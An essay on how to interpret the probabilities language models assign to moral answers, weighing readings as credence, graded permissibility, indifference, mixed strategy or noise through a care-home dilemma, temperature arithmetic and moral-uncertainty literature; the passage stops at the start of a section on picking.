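# What the probabilities in a model's moral outputs mean: credence, permission, indifference, mixed strategy or noise

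## What a model's probabilities are, and five ways to read them

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. Chat assistants and software agents built on these models write by drawing from those probabilities one piece at a time, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Someone who repeatedly asks a model whether a certain lie is wrong or acceptable may get "wrong" in most replies and "acceptable" in the rest. Researchers have used such proportions to study models' moral beliefs, uncertainty and preferences.

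Researchers sometimes read the same probabilities in more than one of these ways. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of 78 moral dilemmas, treats changes in the probabilities a model gives to the points of a seven-point answer scale as changes in both uncertainty and relative preference. But uncertainty and relative preference can vary separately. A person can be sure that two options are about equally good, or know that one is far better but have no idea which.

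Suppose an assistant built on a language model talks with the residents of a care home. One resident has dementia and keeps asking for her husband, who has died. The assistant can tell her that he has died, or it can comfort her without telling her. A tester replays the same conversation 100 times, and the assistant tells her in 70 replays and only comforts her in the other 30. The assistant's policy (the rule that turns a situation into a probability distribution over outputs or actions) seems to give telling her a probability of about 0.7, but it is unclear what this probability is evidence of.

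### From logits to an answer

Before the network can do anything with the conversation, software splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network then gives every token in its vocabulary a real number, its logit; the higher the logit, the likelier the token is to come next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, write it as

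$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

where $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, $N$ is the number of tokens and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user controls. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

Suppose the care-home assistant must answer with a single token, "tell" or "comfort", and every other token has negligible probability. At a given temperature, the two probabilities then depend only on the difference between the two logits. A probability of 0.7 for "tell" means odds of 7 to 3, and the natural logarithm of 7/3 is 0.847, so at temperature 1 the logit for "tell" is 0.847 higher than the logit for "comfort". Sampling divides this difference by the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 raises the difference to 1.695 and the probability of "tell" to 0.845, while a temperature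 of 2 lowers them to 0.424 and 0.604. Near temperature 0, the probability of "tell" is almost 1 and the 30 comforting answers disappear, although the network has not changed.

This is awkward for anyone who treats 0.7 as the model's attitude. Keeling and Street point out that a model's degrees of belief, if it has any, would have to be encoded in its trained weights, whereas the user picks the temperature. They suggest using the training temperature, typically 1, and sampling from the whole distribution. Many systems truncate the distribution. Top-p sampling, for instance, draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold p. With p at 0.6, our assistant would answer "tell" every time. I take the suggestion only as a way to avoid distortion, as do Keeling and Street, who say that a positive reason for linking the undistorted answers to belief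 is still missing.

A temperature of zero also doesn't guarantee one answer in practice. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four commercial models judge the quality of other models' answers ten times on identical inputs at temperature zero. Verdicts flipped at rates from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge and the test. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, ran one open-weight model on two servers with the same prompt, always taking the most likely token, and got different verdicts on 22% of 279 factual claims. Neither study establishes the cause. Ayyagari's suspected causes include rounding differences that depend on how the servers batch requests, and these differences would affect a moral question just as much.

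### When the model reasons first

The temperature formula above covers a one-token answer. Many models now write out reasoning before they answer, sometimes at great length, and temperature then acts on every token of it. The chance of "tell" is a sum over all the reasonings $r$ that the model could write:

$$P(\text{tell}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{tell} \mid r)$$

A toy version shows what goes wrong. In it, the first token of the reasoning determines everything after it, and there are four possible openings. Three of them, with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, lead to "tell". The fourth, with probability 0.30, focuses on the resident's distress and leads to "comfort". This assistant also tells her 70% of the time at temperature 1, but changing the temperature affects it quite differently.

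| Temperature | Chance of "tell", one-token answer | Chance of "tell", toy reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.604 | 0.725 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.647 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.254 |

Lower temperatures make the reasoning assistant choose comfort more often, because its most likely line of reasoning happens to end there. So we can't use an answer frequency measured at one temperature to calculate the frequency at another by dividing 0.847 by the new temperature.

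Real models sometimes behave like the toy, with the verdict nearly fixed once the reasoning is written. Xu asked a model to write its reasoning and then a verdict on each factual claim. Across 279 responses, the median probability of the verdict it gave was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. The effect is weaker in some other models. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the spread of models' verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, when ranking pairs of responses. On one benchmark, reasoning before the verdict cut GPT-4o's average standard deviation from 0.065 to 0.002, but cut that of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B only from 0.318 to 0.215. In either case, the verdict's probability depends on the particular reasoning that came before it. A fresh sample may contain different reasoning and end with the opposite verdict, at a probability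 just as close to 1.

Keeling and Street's remedy is also harder to apply here because developers often recommend other settings for reasoning models. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that models that always reason before answering cannot give valid outputs without random sampling, and runs them at temperature 0.6 with a truncated distribution.

### Three numbers that could each be 0.7

The first candidate is the verdict-token probability, the probability that a model assigns to a single answer token such as "wrong", "A" or "yes". Since several tokens can express the same answer, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the "yes" tokens and divides by the total for "yes" and "no" together. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) labels two alternatives 1 and 2 and reads the choice probability directly from the network's output, before any sampling. This worked well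 in that study because the two labels held nearly all of the probability.

Reading a model's verdict from its first-token probabilities does not always work. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models by asking which of two responses was better. On 12% to 49% of pairs, the models would have opened with something other than a verdict. When the researchers forced a reading from the first token on those pairs, swapping the order of the responses reversed the verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the model wrote its answer out. Nearly all of the forced reversals occurred because the model picked whichever response came first. A probability of 0.7 obtained this way could therefore reflect the order of the responses in the prompt.

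Answer frequency is the share of repeated samples in which a model gives a certain answer or takes a certain action, such as the 70 in 100 in the care-home case. It carries sampling error (with 100 samples, the underlying probability could easily be anything from 0.61 to 0.79). Somebody also has to sort the replies by meaning, and some will fit neither option. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) therefore defines the chance that a response resolves the dilemma at all separately from the chance that it goes a certain way if it does. If our assistant told the resident in 35 replays, comforted her in 15 and changed the subject in 50, it would favour telling by 70 to 30 among the replays that settled the matter, but it would tell her in only about a third of all replays. A format that allows only two tokens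 hides the difference between these two rates.

Verdict-token probability and answer frequency can agree. Jaipersaud and Creager found that the choice read from a single token almost perfectly predicted the model's later action. But they studied only one model in one setting, and the Qwen3 figures show that the two measures can differ greatly.

A model can also state its confidence in words, as when it writes "I am 70% sure that telling her is wrong". The model generates that figure token by token, like the rest of its text, so *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats it as a separate channel. For factual questions, stated confidence may be the better guide. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that after developers have trained a model on human preferences, its stated confidence can match its accuracy better than its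 token probabilities do. Checking that match requires known correct answers, which the care-home dilemma lacks.

Comparisons between a model's stated confidence and its token probability can change greatly with the text that precedes the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each model's answers and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

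### Verdicts and choices

A probability can attach to a verdict about an act ("telling her is wrong") or to the choice of an act (telling her). Measuring each takes a different question, and there is no reason to expect the same number from both. Someone who is 70% confident that telling her is wrong, and who sees nothing else at stake, will probably refrain every time rather than tell her on three occasions out of ten. Conversely, a carer might tell some residents and comfort others without thinking either act wrong.

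*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presented 28 models with moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. It sampled answers at temperature 1, using six question forms that varied the wording and ordering of the same question, and estimated how likely each model was to choose each action. The method is careful, and many later studies need something like it, but it directly measures choices, and inferring moral beliefs from them requires a further premise. The care-home split is also a choice frequency, so reading it as a belief requires such a premise too.

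### Five readings

**Credence.** The number is a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, in a moral proposition such as "telling her is wrong". The doubt may be about the facts, such as whether she will remember the news an hour later, or about moral principle, such as whether a kind evasion wrongs her. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes both kinds as standard in the philosophy of moral uncertainty.

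**Graded permissibility.** Telling her is permissible to degree 0.7. Someone who believes this may be certain of it, much as one can be certain that a man is fairly tall.

**Indifference or incomparability.** The assistant has no preference between the options but had to give an answer. If it is indifferent, it values the two equally, so a small improvement to one, such as having a nurse free to sit with her after the news, settles the choice. If the options are incomparable, it has no preference even though they are not equally good, and the same improvement may not settle the choice.

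**Mixed strategy.** The assistant deliberately follows a rule that chooses among actions with set probabilities. These probabilities serve a purpose, such as giving each of several people a fair chance at something or keeping an opponent from predicting the next move.

**Noise.** The variation comes from random sampling, or from the model's sensitivity to details such as which option the prompt lists first, and doesn't express an attitude.

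### Why the reading matters

Suppose the care-home assistant also allots the last seat on a minibus outing. Two residents want it, and the staff have chosen a weighted draw that gives a 70% chance to the one who has missed more trips. Over 100 simulated draws, she gets the seat 70 times. An auditor who sees only the counts cannot tell this draw apart from the 70/30 split over the dead husband. If that split is noise, the auditor can reasonably ask for the same answer every time, since whether a grieving woman hears the truth should not depend on a random number. If the auditor asked for the same consistency in the minibus case, one resident would always get the seat, and the other would lose the chance the draw was meant to provide.

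A consistency demand is a condition that outputs must meet to count as coherent under a given reading. "Answer the same way every time" is one example. A reading licenses a demand when, if the reading is true of the model, outputs that break the demand would show a fault in whatever the reading attributes to the model. If 0.7 is a credence that telling her is wrong, then the credence that telling her is not wrong should be 0.3. Nothing comparable follows if 0.7 is how often the assistant picks one of two options that it ranks equally.

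A model that fails such a test may have incoherent credences or no credences at all, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Passing can be just as uninformative, because a researcher who normalises over "yes" and "no" makes the two figures sum to 1 by construction. A test of whether the model's credences add up therefore has to ask in separate prompts whether the act is wrong and whether it is not wrong.

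## The probability as moral credence

If 0.7 is a credence, the care-home assistant thinks it ought to tell the resident but is only fairly confident of this. Let R be the claim that telling her is right, so the assistant's credence in R is 0.7. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that exactly one of the two options is right, so that if R is false, the assistant ought to comfort her without telling her.

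### What a credence has to satisfy

The most influential theory of credence is Bayesianism, which requires degrees of belief to obey the axioms of probability. Vallinder (2018) gives three axioms in *Bayesian Variations*: no claim has a credence below 0; a claim that must be true has a credence of 1; and when two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences.

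"R or not R" is bound to be true, and its two halves exclude each other, so the credences in R and not-R must sum to 1. The rule for conjunctions takes one more step. Let F be the claim that the resident will forget the news within an hour. R can be true with F or without it, so

$$P(R) = P(R \text{ and } F) + P(R \text{ and not } F)$$

and since the last term cannot be negative, "R and F" can never be likelier than R. An assistant that gives 0.7 to "telling her is right" and 0.75 to "telling her is right and she will soon forget it" has incoherent credences.

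The same equation shows how evidence should change the number. Suppose the assistant is 0.6 confident that the resident will remember the news. If she remembers, its credence in R is 0.9, because she could then grieve and stop asking. If she forgets, its credence is 0.4. Its overall credence is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. If a nurse then reports that the resident always forgets such news, and the assistant believes the nurse, its credence in R should drop to 0.4. If the number stays at 0.7, either the assistant's credences are inconsistent or the 0.7 was not a credence.

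Moral arguments are harder to handle than nurses' reports because an argument may raise something the agent had never considered. Vallinder calls this awareness growth. The ordinary rules for updating do not apply to it, and he finds the rational constraints on such changes much weaker. So a good new argument may change the credence, but no formula determines by how much.

If the probability is a credence, it should not change when "comfort" is listed before "tell" or when the temperature changes, because a credence attaches to a proposition and neither change alters the proposition. Wording is slightly less clear, because a rational person can fail to notice that two sentences mean the same thing. Someone who doesn't know that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet may believe a sentence about one and doubt the same sentence about the other. That excuse doesn't apply to "Is it right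 to tell her?" and "Would telling her be right?", which plainly ask the same question.

A credence can also be imprecise, covering a range of numbers instead of one. Vallinder thinks imprecision is especially reasonable in ethics, where people can seldom say exactly how much of one good is worth a given amount of another. If an assistant's credence in R ranges from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, its credence in not-R should range from 0.2 to 0.4. A reader cannot tell from a single output of 0.7 whether the assistant's credence is a range or exactly 0.7.

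### Bets that nobody settles

The Dutch book argument gives one reason why the two credences should sum to 1. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money however things turn out. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.7 in R and 0.5 in not-R, and treats its credences as fair prices. It will pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if R is true, and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if R is false. The tickets cost £1.20 together and exactly one will pay out, so it loses 20p either way. If its credences summed to 0.9, it would sell both tickets for 90p and have to pay out £1, losing 10p.

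Nobody will ever pay out a bet on R. Vallinder replies that the same is true of many factual claims, such as how fast the universe will be expanding after all intelligent life has died. He prefers a version of the argument, due to the philosopher David Christensen, in which nobody needs to bet. In this version, credences only mark certain prices as fair, and they are defective if they mark as fair a set of bets that is logically certain to lose.

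The common view that basic moral truths are necessarily true creates a subtler difficulty. A bet against a necessary truth is certain to lose, so the argument seems to require everyone to be completely certain of every such truth. Vallinder avoids this by using Anna Mahtani's account of a sure loss, on which the bettor must lose under every interpretation of the non-logical words in the claims. The argument then requires a credence of 1 only in claims that are true under every interpretation, such as "Telling her is right or it is not". It doesn't require certainty in "Telling her is right", because that claim is false under some interpretations.

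The accuracy argument doesn't involve money. It measures the error of a credence as its squared distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Credences of 0.7 in R and 0.5 in not-R have a total error of 0.34 if R is true and 0.74 if it is false. Lowering both by 0.1, to 0.6 and 0.4, makes them coherent and reduces the error to 0.32 or 0.72. The coherent pair is therefore closer to the truth whether or not R is true. Vallinder cites a theorem that generalizes this result to every scoring rule under which rational believers expect their own credences to score best.

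For moral claims this seems the better of the two arguments, since it needs no payout and no assumption about what money is worth under rival moral theories. But it requires that there be a truth for the credences to approximate. Vallinder assumes that moral judgements are beliefs and leaves open whether either argument holds if they are not.

### From credence to action

None of this connects a credence of 0.7 with telling her in 70 replays out of 100. Suppose the two possible mistakes are equally bad. An assistant that always tells her acts rightly with probability 0.7. If it tells her 70% of the time, it acts rightly when it tells and R is true, or when it comforts and R is false, and the probability of that is

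$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

Psychologists call this habit probability matching. It does worse than always choosing the more likely option, except at credences of 0, 0.5 and 1, where the two do equally well.

Still, there is a case for spreading the choices. If 100 residents are in the same position, always telling is right for all of them or for none, while a 70/30 split is right for at least 30. A designer who especially wants to avoid being wrong every time might accept a lower expected number of residents treated rightly in exchange. How much to hedge depends on how strong that aversion is. If the value of treating a share $s$ of residents rightly grows as the logarithm of $s$, the best share to tell is 0.7. If it grows as the square root of $s$, the best share is about 0.84. So the frequency equals the credence only under one attitude to risk, and that attitude is odd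 here because a resident whom the assistant wrongs gains nothing from its having treated somebody else well.

The gap widens when the mistakes are unequal. The leading proposal for acting under moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is a score for how strongly a moral view favours an action. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, adapt it to trained agents. The agent weights each view's score by its credence in that view, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total:

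$$EC(a) = \sum_i C_i\,W_i(a)$$

Here $C_i$ is the credence in view $i$ and $W_i(a)$ is the score of action $a$ under view $i$. Suppose wrongly telling the resident is ten times as bad as wrongly keeping silent.

| | R true (0.7) | R false (0.3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell | 0 | −10 | −3.0 |
| Comfort | −1 | 0 | −0.7 |

The assistant should never tell her, although it thinks telling is probably right. It would tell her only if its credence that telling is right were above 10/11, or about 0.91. An auditor who saw 100 comforting answers could not distinguish a credence of 0.1 from one of 0.9.

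Some philosophers and computer scientists think this rule gives too much weight to the stakes. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, imagine a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the first room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the second. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory that mildly favours the second room, and 0.01 in a theory of absolute duties that favours the first by a margin of thousands. Expected choiceworthiness is −11.98 for the first room and −100.99 for the second, so the robot chooses the first room because of a theory it considers very unlikely to be true.

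The result also depends on the units in which each theory is scored. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a theory scored in "micro-utils" gets undue weight against one scored in "utils", and there may be no common scale for theories as different as utilitarianism and a system of duties. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend rescaling such theories so that their scores have the same variance. If we treat the two columns of the table as incomparable theories and rescale them this way, the tenfold difference vanishes and the assistant should always tell. It should also always tell under Szabo and colleagues' preferred rule, which ranks actions by their credence-weighted median score. These rules give different answers about the resident, but none of them leads to telling her 70 times in 100.

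The behaviour of an agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness can still reveal its credence. With a credence of 0.7, the assistant tells her as long as wrongful telling is less than 7/3 times as bad as wrongful silence. A tester who varied the stakes and found where the choice flipped could infer the 0.7 credence, even though the frequency of telling at each setting was 0 or 1. Economists in the tradition of Leonard Savage similarly infer credences from patterns of preference. The method only works if the agent accepts the stakes that the tester describes, which is a demanding assumption when the stakes are moral.

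Asking a model for verdicts instead of actions does not make its output probabilities reflect its moral credences, because giving a verdict is also an action. An agent that is 0.7 confident that telling her is right, and wants to be correct, will answer "telling her is right" every time, or say each time that telling her is probably right.

### Agents whose frequencies would match their credences

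Thompson sampling is an exception. William R. Thompson proposed it in 1933 as a way to choose between medical treatments while still learning which works better. The agent chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the current evidence. An assistant using this method with a credence of 0.7 in R would tell her in about 70 replays out of 100.

The mixture is useful because the agent learns from the outcomes, but in the care home it can learn only some of what it needs to know. The assistant could find out whether the woman remembers the news, how long her distress lasts and whether she stops asking. No outcome would show whether letting her spend a calm afternoon under a false belief wrongs her. Thompson sampling also ignores how much is at stake. With the numbers in the table, its average loss is 2.31 per conversation, against 0.7 for always comforting, which is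 a large loss to accept for an experiment on a bereaved woman.

This explanation of a 70/30 split is fairly easy to test. If the assistant is exploring, its frequency of telling should drift towards 0 or 1 as it sees how its conversations turn out. Exploring also has no point if nothing carries over from one conversation to the next, in memory or through further training.

Toby Newberry and Toby Ord give a different rationale in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. They favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If 70 delegates vote for telling her and 30 for comforting her, the assistant tells her with probability 0.7.

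Random voting is attractive because a minority theory keeps some influence, whereas under majority rule the 30 delegates would lose every such vote. Ecoffet and Lehman defend a related principle of "proportional say", under which a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the scale of its scores. They also give a technical reason why a designer might consider randomness. By Arrow's impossibility theorem, a deterministic voting system must be a dictatorship if it never picks an option that every voter ranks below another, and never switches its choice between two options because a third becomes available. Random voting seems to avoid this problem, but Ecoffet and Lehman think it has significant problems of its own, and neither of their main methods uses it. In one of these methods, Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget of votes to use over a series of decisions.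 The agent weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total.

Even in Newberry and Ord's parliament, the frequencies need not match the credences, because delegates can bargain before they vote. If the party that favors comforting has ten times as much at stake over this resident, it can offer its support on another question in exchange for votes on this one. If all 100 delegates then back comforting, it is certain to win. The frequencies stay at 70/30 only if the parties have nothing to trade. It's also debatable whether fairness to theories matters, since a moral theory can't be wronged in the way a resident can if she never had a chance of a seat on the minibus.

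### Certitude, importance and robustness

The table needed one set of numbers for how confident the assistant is and another for how much each mistake matters. Michael Smith distinguished these two features of moral judgement, and a third, in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002). Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, summarises them as certitude (how confident someone is), importance (how much they think the thing matters) and robustness (how stable their confidence is as they get new information).

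A single probability cannot represent all three. An assistant may be unsure whether it has a grave duty to tell her, or quite sure that it has a slight one. Smith observes that motivation should vary with both certitude and importance, so the assistant might be equally motivated in both cases. If we multiply the two, a credence of 0.9 in a reason of weight 1 gives the same result as a credence of 0.1 in a reason of weight 9. A choice frequency that tracked strength of motivation would therefore not distinguish certitude from importance.

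Robustness, meaning how little a credence would change with new information, is a separate property. Two assistants can both have a credence of 0.7 when one has already taken the nurse's report into account and the other would fall to 0.4 on hearing it. Robustness also differs from confidence, as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord show with the example of someone who holds strong moral opinions but changes them with whichever newspaper she reads. Sampling the same prompt 100 times cannot measure robustness, because the model receives no new information between samples.

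Smith was arguing against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are desires, or something like them, rather than beliefs. Desires vary in strength and duration. If duration represents robustness, strength has to represent both certitude and importance, which it can't do when the two differ. This matters for language models because a trained tendency to choose "tell" may resemble a strength of desire at least as much as a degree of belief. The arguments for coherence above assumed that moral judgements are beliefs.

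Lenman, a non-cognitivist, suggests that being unsure whether lying is wrong means being unsure whether an improved version of oneself, better informed and cleverer, would want one not to lie. Certitude is then one's confidence about what the improved self would want, and importance is how strongly it would want it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that this covers only an empirical question about a hypothetical person, and that one could be certain what the improved self would want and still wonder whether it was right. Michael Ridge, who agrees that certitude, importance and robustness must be kept apart, tries to meet this objection by making certitude depend partly on how strongly one desires to follow an idealised advisor of this kind, relative to one's other desires. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that falling in love would then reduce a person's moral certainty, merely because it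 strengthens competing desires.

Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, separates certitude from importance using an attitude that the philosopher Mark Schroeder calls "being for". On this account, thinking that murder is wrong means being for blaming people for murder. The degree to which someone is for it represents certitude, and the degree of blame represents importance. Someone who is sure that tax evasion is a minor wrong is strongly for blaming people mildly for it. Sepielli adds that non-cognitivists need this kind of structure anyway, to explain what moral words mean inside complex sentences such as "murder is not wrong".

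Bykvist and Olson (2012), in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, accept that the two degrees can vary separately but deny that the attitude of being for behaves like confidence. Depression can sap a person's motivation to praise charity work without making her doubt that charity work is right. A demon's threat could make someone strongly favour praising an act without being at all confident that it is right. It is also unclear what it would mean for a belief that 2 + 2 = 4 to be stronger than an attitude of being for something.

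Bykvist and Olson's objection to Sepielli's scale targets the demand that credences sum to 1. Desires have no natural maximum, so Sepielli stipulates one: everyone is for "blaming or not blaming" to degree 1, just as everyone should be certain that an act is wrong or not wrong. Bykvist and Olson find this absurd, because it means that anyone less than fully for blaming an act must be more strongly for a tautology. Nobody is more in favour of being happy or not being happy than of being happy. A defender could say that being for is a technical notion and need not work like ordinary favouring. But Schroeder introduced it as a state that motivates action, and nobody can be motivated to blame-or-not-blame.

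Even if non-cognitivists can identify a moral attitude that comes in degrees, they must also explain why it is irrational for those degrees to break the axioms of probability. In *Expressivism, Normative Uncertainty, and Arguments for Probabilism* (2019), Julia Staffel examines whether they can adapt the standard arguments. If none works, the case for coherent moral credences depends on moral judgements being beliefs, for people as much as for machines. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord would count that against non-cognitivism, because they think people can obviously be uncertain about fundamental moral questions and any theory of moral judgement must allow for this.

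### Evidence that a language model has credences

Language models might lack moral credences even if people have them. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. Researchers can train a small network, called a probe, that uses a model's internal activity to predict better than chance whether a statement is true. This shows that the model contains information about truth, but not that it has beliefs. Keeling and Street point out that desires that happened to correlate with the truth could allow the same predictions.

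Keeling and Street then ask whether the usual measurements would find credences if a model had them. When a model states its confidence in words, the figure is itself a random draw, so any single report could be off by luck. This objection is modest, since a thermometer with random errors is still useful if we take enough readings, and they allow that the spread of many reports might be informative. Their discussion of self-reports raises the more serious worry that a model, having learned to imitate human language, could produce "I am 70% sure" without having the state that people report with those words.

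Even undistorted answer frequencies can't be read as credences without a mechanism that would make a credence of 0.7 show up as 70 answers in 100. Keeling and Street found this link to belief missing. The matching calculation makes such a mechanism harder to supply, because a model that had it would answer less accurately than its credences allow. Next-token training ties a model's probabilities to word frequencies in text, but how often people write something is not a degree of confidence that it is right.

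Output probabilities are assigned to tokens, so a researcher needs a principle for converting them into credences, which are about propositions. Keeling and Street try three principles, the first of which equates the credence with the probability of "Yes". This fails because "yes" and "absolutely" also affirm the claim. The second adds up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens, but some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens ("Basingstoke" is their example), so the totals for yes and no add up to less than 1. The third divides the affirmative total by the combined total for yes and no, and *Auditing the Judge* measures a verdict this way. The two values then sum to 1, but the method ignores answers such as "perhaps" and "unlikely", which also express a view.

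That loss could be large for moral questions. A model that puts 0.42 on "yes", 0.18 on "no" and 0.40 on "it depends" gets the same 0.7 credence in "yes" as one that splits 0.70 to 0.30, although it looks much less committed. Counting the hedged answers would require a rule for combining, say, a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably", and Keeling and Street see no obvious one.

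Rewording the question can also change the probabilities. A researcher could average over several wordings, but Keeling and Street say that such a method would need its own justification. Averaging could also hide the inconsistency. If a model gives 0.95 with one wording and 0.45 with another, the mean is 0.7, but the model still fails one of the requirements for a credence.

Models may still have moral credences, but an isolated 0.7 is poor evidence of one. The evidence would be much better if a model's probabilities summed to 1 across separate prompts, fell when the nurse reported that the resident forgets, and didn't change when the options were swapped. Even then, the model might only have learned to imitate someone coherent.

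### Calibration without an answer key

Researchers can also check probabilities on factual questions for calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 0.8 turn out to be true. Moral claims have no agreed answer key, so researchers who want to score a model's probabilities on them have to use human judgements instead.

The model's number then becomes a forecast of what people say, and the right forecast depends on how the researcher defines the answer to each dilemma. Suppose 70% of people think the assistant should tell the resident. The ideal forecast is 0.7 if the answer is the opinion of one randomly chosen person, and 1 if it is the majority opinion. Neither number measures how confident the model should be that telling her is right, because a model could predict the majority opinion perfectly while giving it no credence.

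Szabo and colleagues define an agent's credence in a moral theory as the extent to which a given society advocates it. This quantity is useful for building a robot that the public will accept, and surveys can measure it. But a society's support for a theory can rise while the reasons for believing it stay the same, so credence about what is right should not automatically rise with that support.

A good score also would not show that the model has credences. Keeling and Street quote a warning from Stephanie Lin and her colleagues that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual". When moral questions are scored against people's opinions, the test measures how well the model imitates people.

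Calibration can still test the factual part of a moral credence. The assistant was 0.6 confident that the resident would remember the news, and the staff could check many such forecasts against how often residents do remember. They have no comparable way to check its 0.9 credence that telling her is right if she will remember.

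## The probability as permission, indifference or incomparability

A 70/30 split need not reflect any doubt. The care-home assistant may be certain that it is permissible to tell the resident about her husband's death, and equally certain that it is permissible to comfort her without telling her. If so, it should answer "permissible" every time a tester asks about either act separately. It can still choose either one, and its certainty that both are permissible gives no reason to expect it to tell her 70 times in 100 rather than 50 or 95.

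The sums change too. Credences that each option is the only right one must not exceed 1 in total. But "telling her is permissible" and "comforting her is permissible" can both be true, and an assistant can coherently give each of them a credence of 0.9. Since

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

cannot exceed 1, the assistant only has to give at least 0.8 to the claim that both acts are permissible. A tester who adds the two verdicts, gets 1.8 and reports an incoherent model has misread the question.

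### Permissible to a degree

Two scores of 0.9 could also come from an assistant that is sure of everything. In *Ethics in the Gray Area*, the philosopher Martin Peterson sets out the gradualist hypothesis that moral language should include concepts such as "somewhat right" and "almost entirely right", and that some acts really fit them. He treats "permissible" as equivalent to "right", so on his view acts can also be somewhat permissible. On the rival binary theory, every act that has a moral status is either right or wrong.

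A gradualist might think that telling the resident is permissible to degree 0.9, because it respects her but hurts her, and that comforting her is also permissible to degree 0.9, because it spares her but leaves her deceived. These degrees don't have to sum to 1 or any other number. The decimals are also more precise than Peterson's view, which leaves open whether there are infinitely many shades of grey or only a few. If there are only a few, the difference between 0.70 and 0.72 may mean nothing.

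New information helps distinguish a degree from a credence. An assistant with a credence of 0.9 that telling her is permissible should move to 0 or 1 once its doubt is settled. A gradualist can stay at 0.9 even after learning everything relevant. A tester could also offer "partly right and partly wrong" as an answer. A convinced gradualist should choose it in every sample, whereas someone merely unsure which of the two labels fits should not.

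A higher probability on "wrong" may also track how much is at stake or how clearly "wrong" applies. Murder is more wrong than speeding in the sense that more is at stake, but Peterson notes that this is compatible with the binary theory, because both acts can be wrong without qualification. He illustrates vagueness with Tom Dougherty's example of a noisy party, which is clearly not wrong at 8 pm, clearly wrong at 3 am, and neither clearly wrong nor clearly acceptable at midnight. A gradualist can accept such borderline cases but doesn't need them, since the line between "right" and "somewhat right and somewhat wrong" could be sharp.

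None of this determines how often the assistant should do anything. One of the main questions of Peterson's book is what a conscientious agent should do when every option is somewhat right and somewhat wrong. A natural answer is to take the option with the highest degree of rightness, so the assistant would either always tell her or never tell her, unless the degrees tie. The hypothesis gives no reason why an act permissible to degree 0.7 should happen 70% of the time.

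### What a forced choice throws away

Suppose the tester makes the assistant choose between the tokens "tell" and "comfort" instead of asking about each act separately. Suppose also that each token's probability is proportional to how permissible the assistant considers the act it names.

| Degree for telling | Degree for comforting | Probability of "tell" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
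| 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.70 |

If probabilities are proportional to degrees of permissibility, an assistant that considers both options almost entirely permissible (0.9 each) gives the same even split as one that considers both almost entirely wrong (0.1 each). Real networks need not follow this proportional rule, but the information about how permissible the options are overall is lost even if they don't. With two tokens, softmax depends only on the difference between their logits, so raising or lowering both equally doesn't change the probabilities.

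Forced choices cause a similar problem when people make them. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, imagines a community deciding between planting trees and building a playground. Anna prefers the trees, while Basel and Cora are indifferent. If each must name one project, Basel and Cora may both name the playground, which then wins two votes to one although nobody prefers it. Gerasimou proposes letting people name more than one option. The equivalent for a language model is to allow the answer "either" and, in a moral case, "neither".

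### Picking

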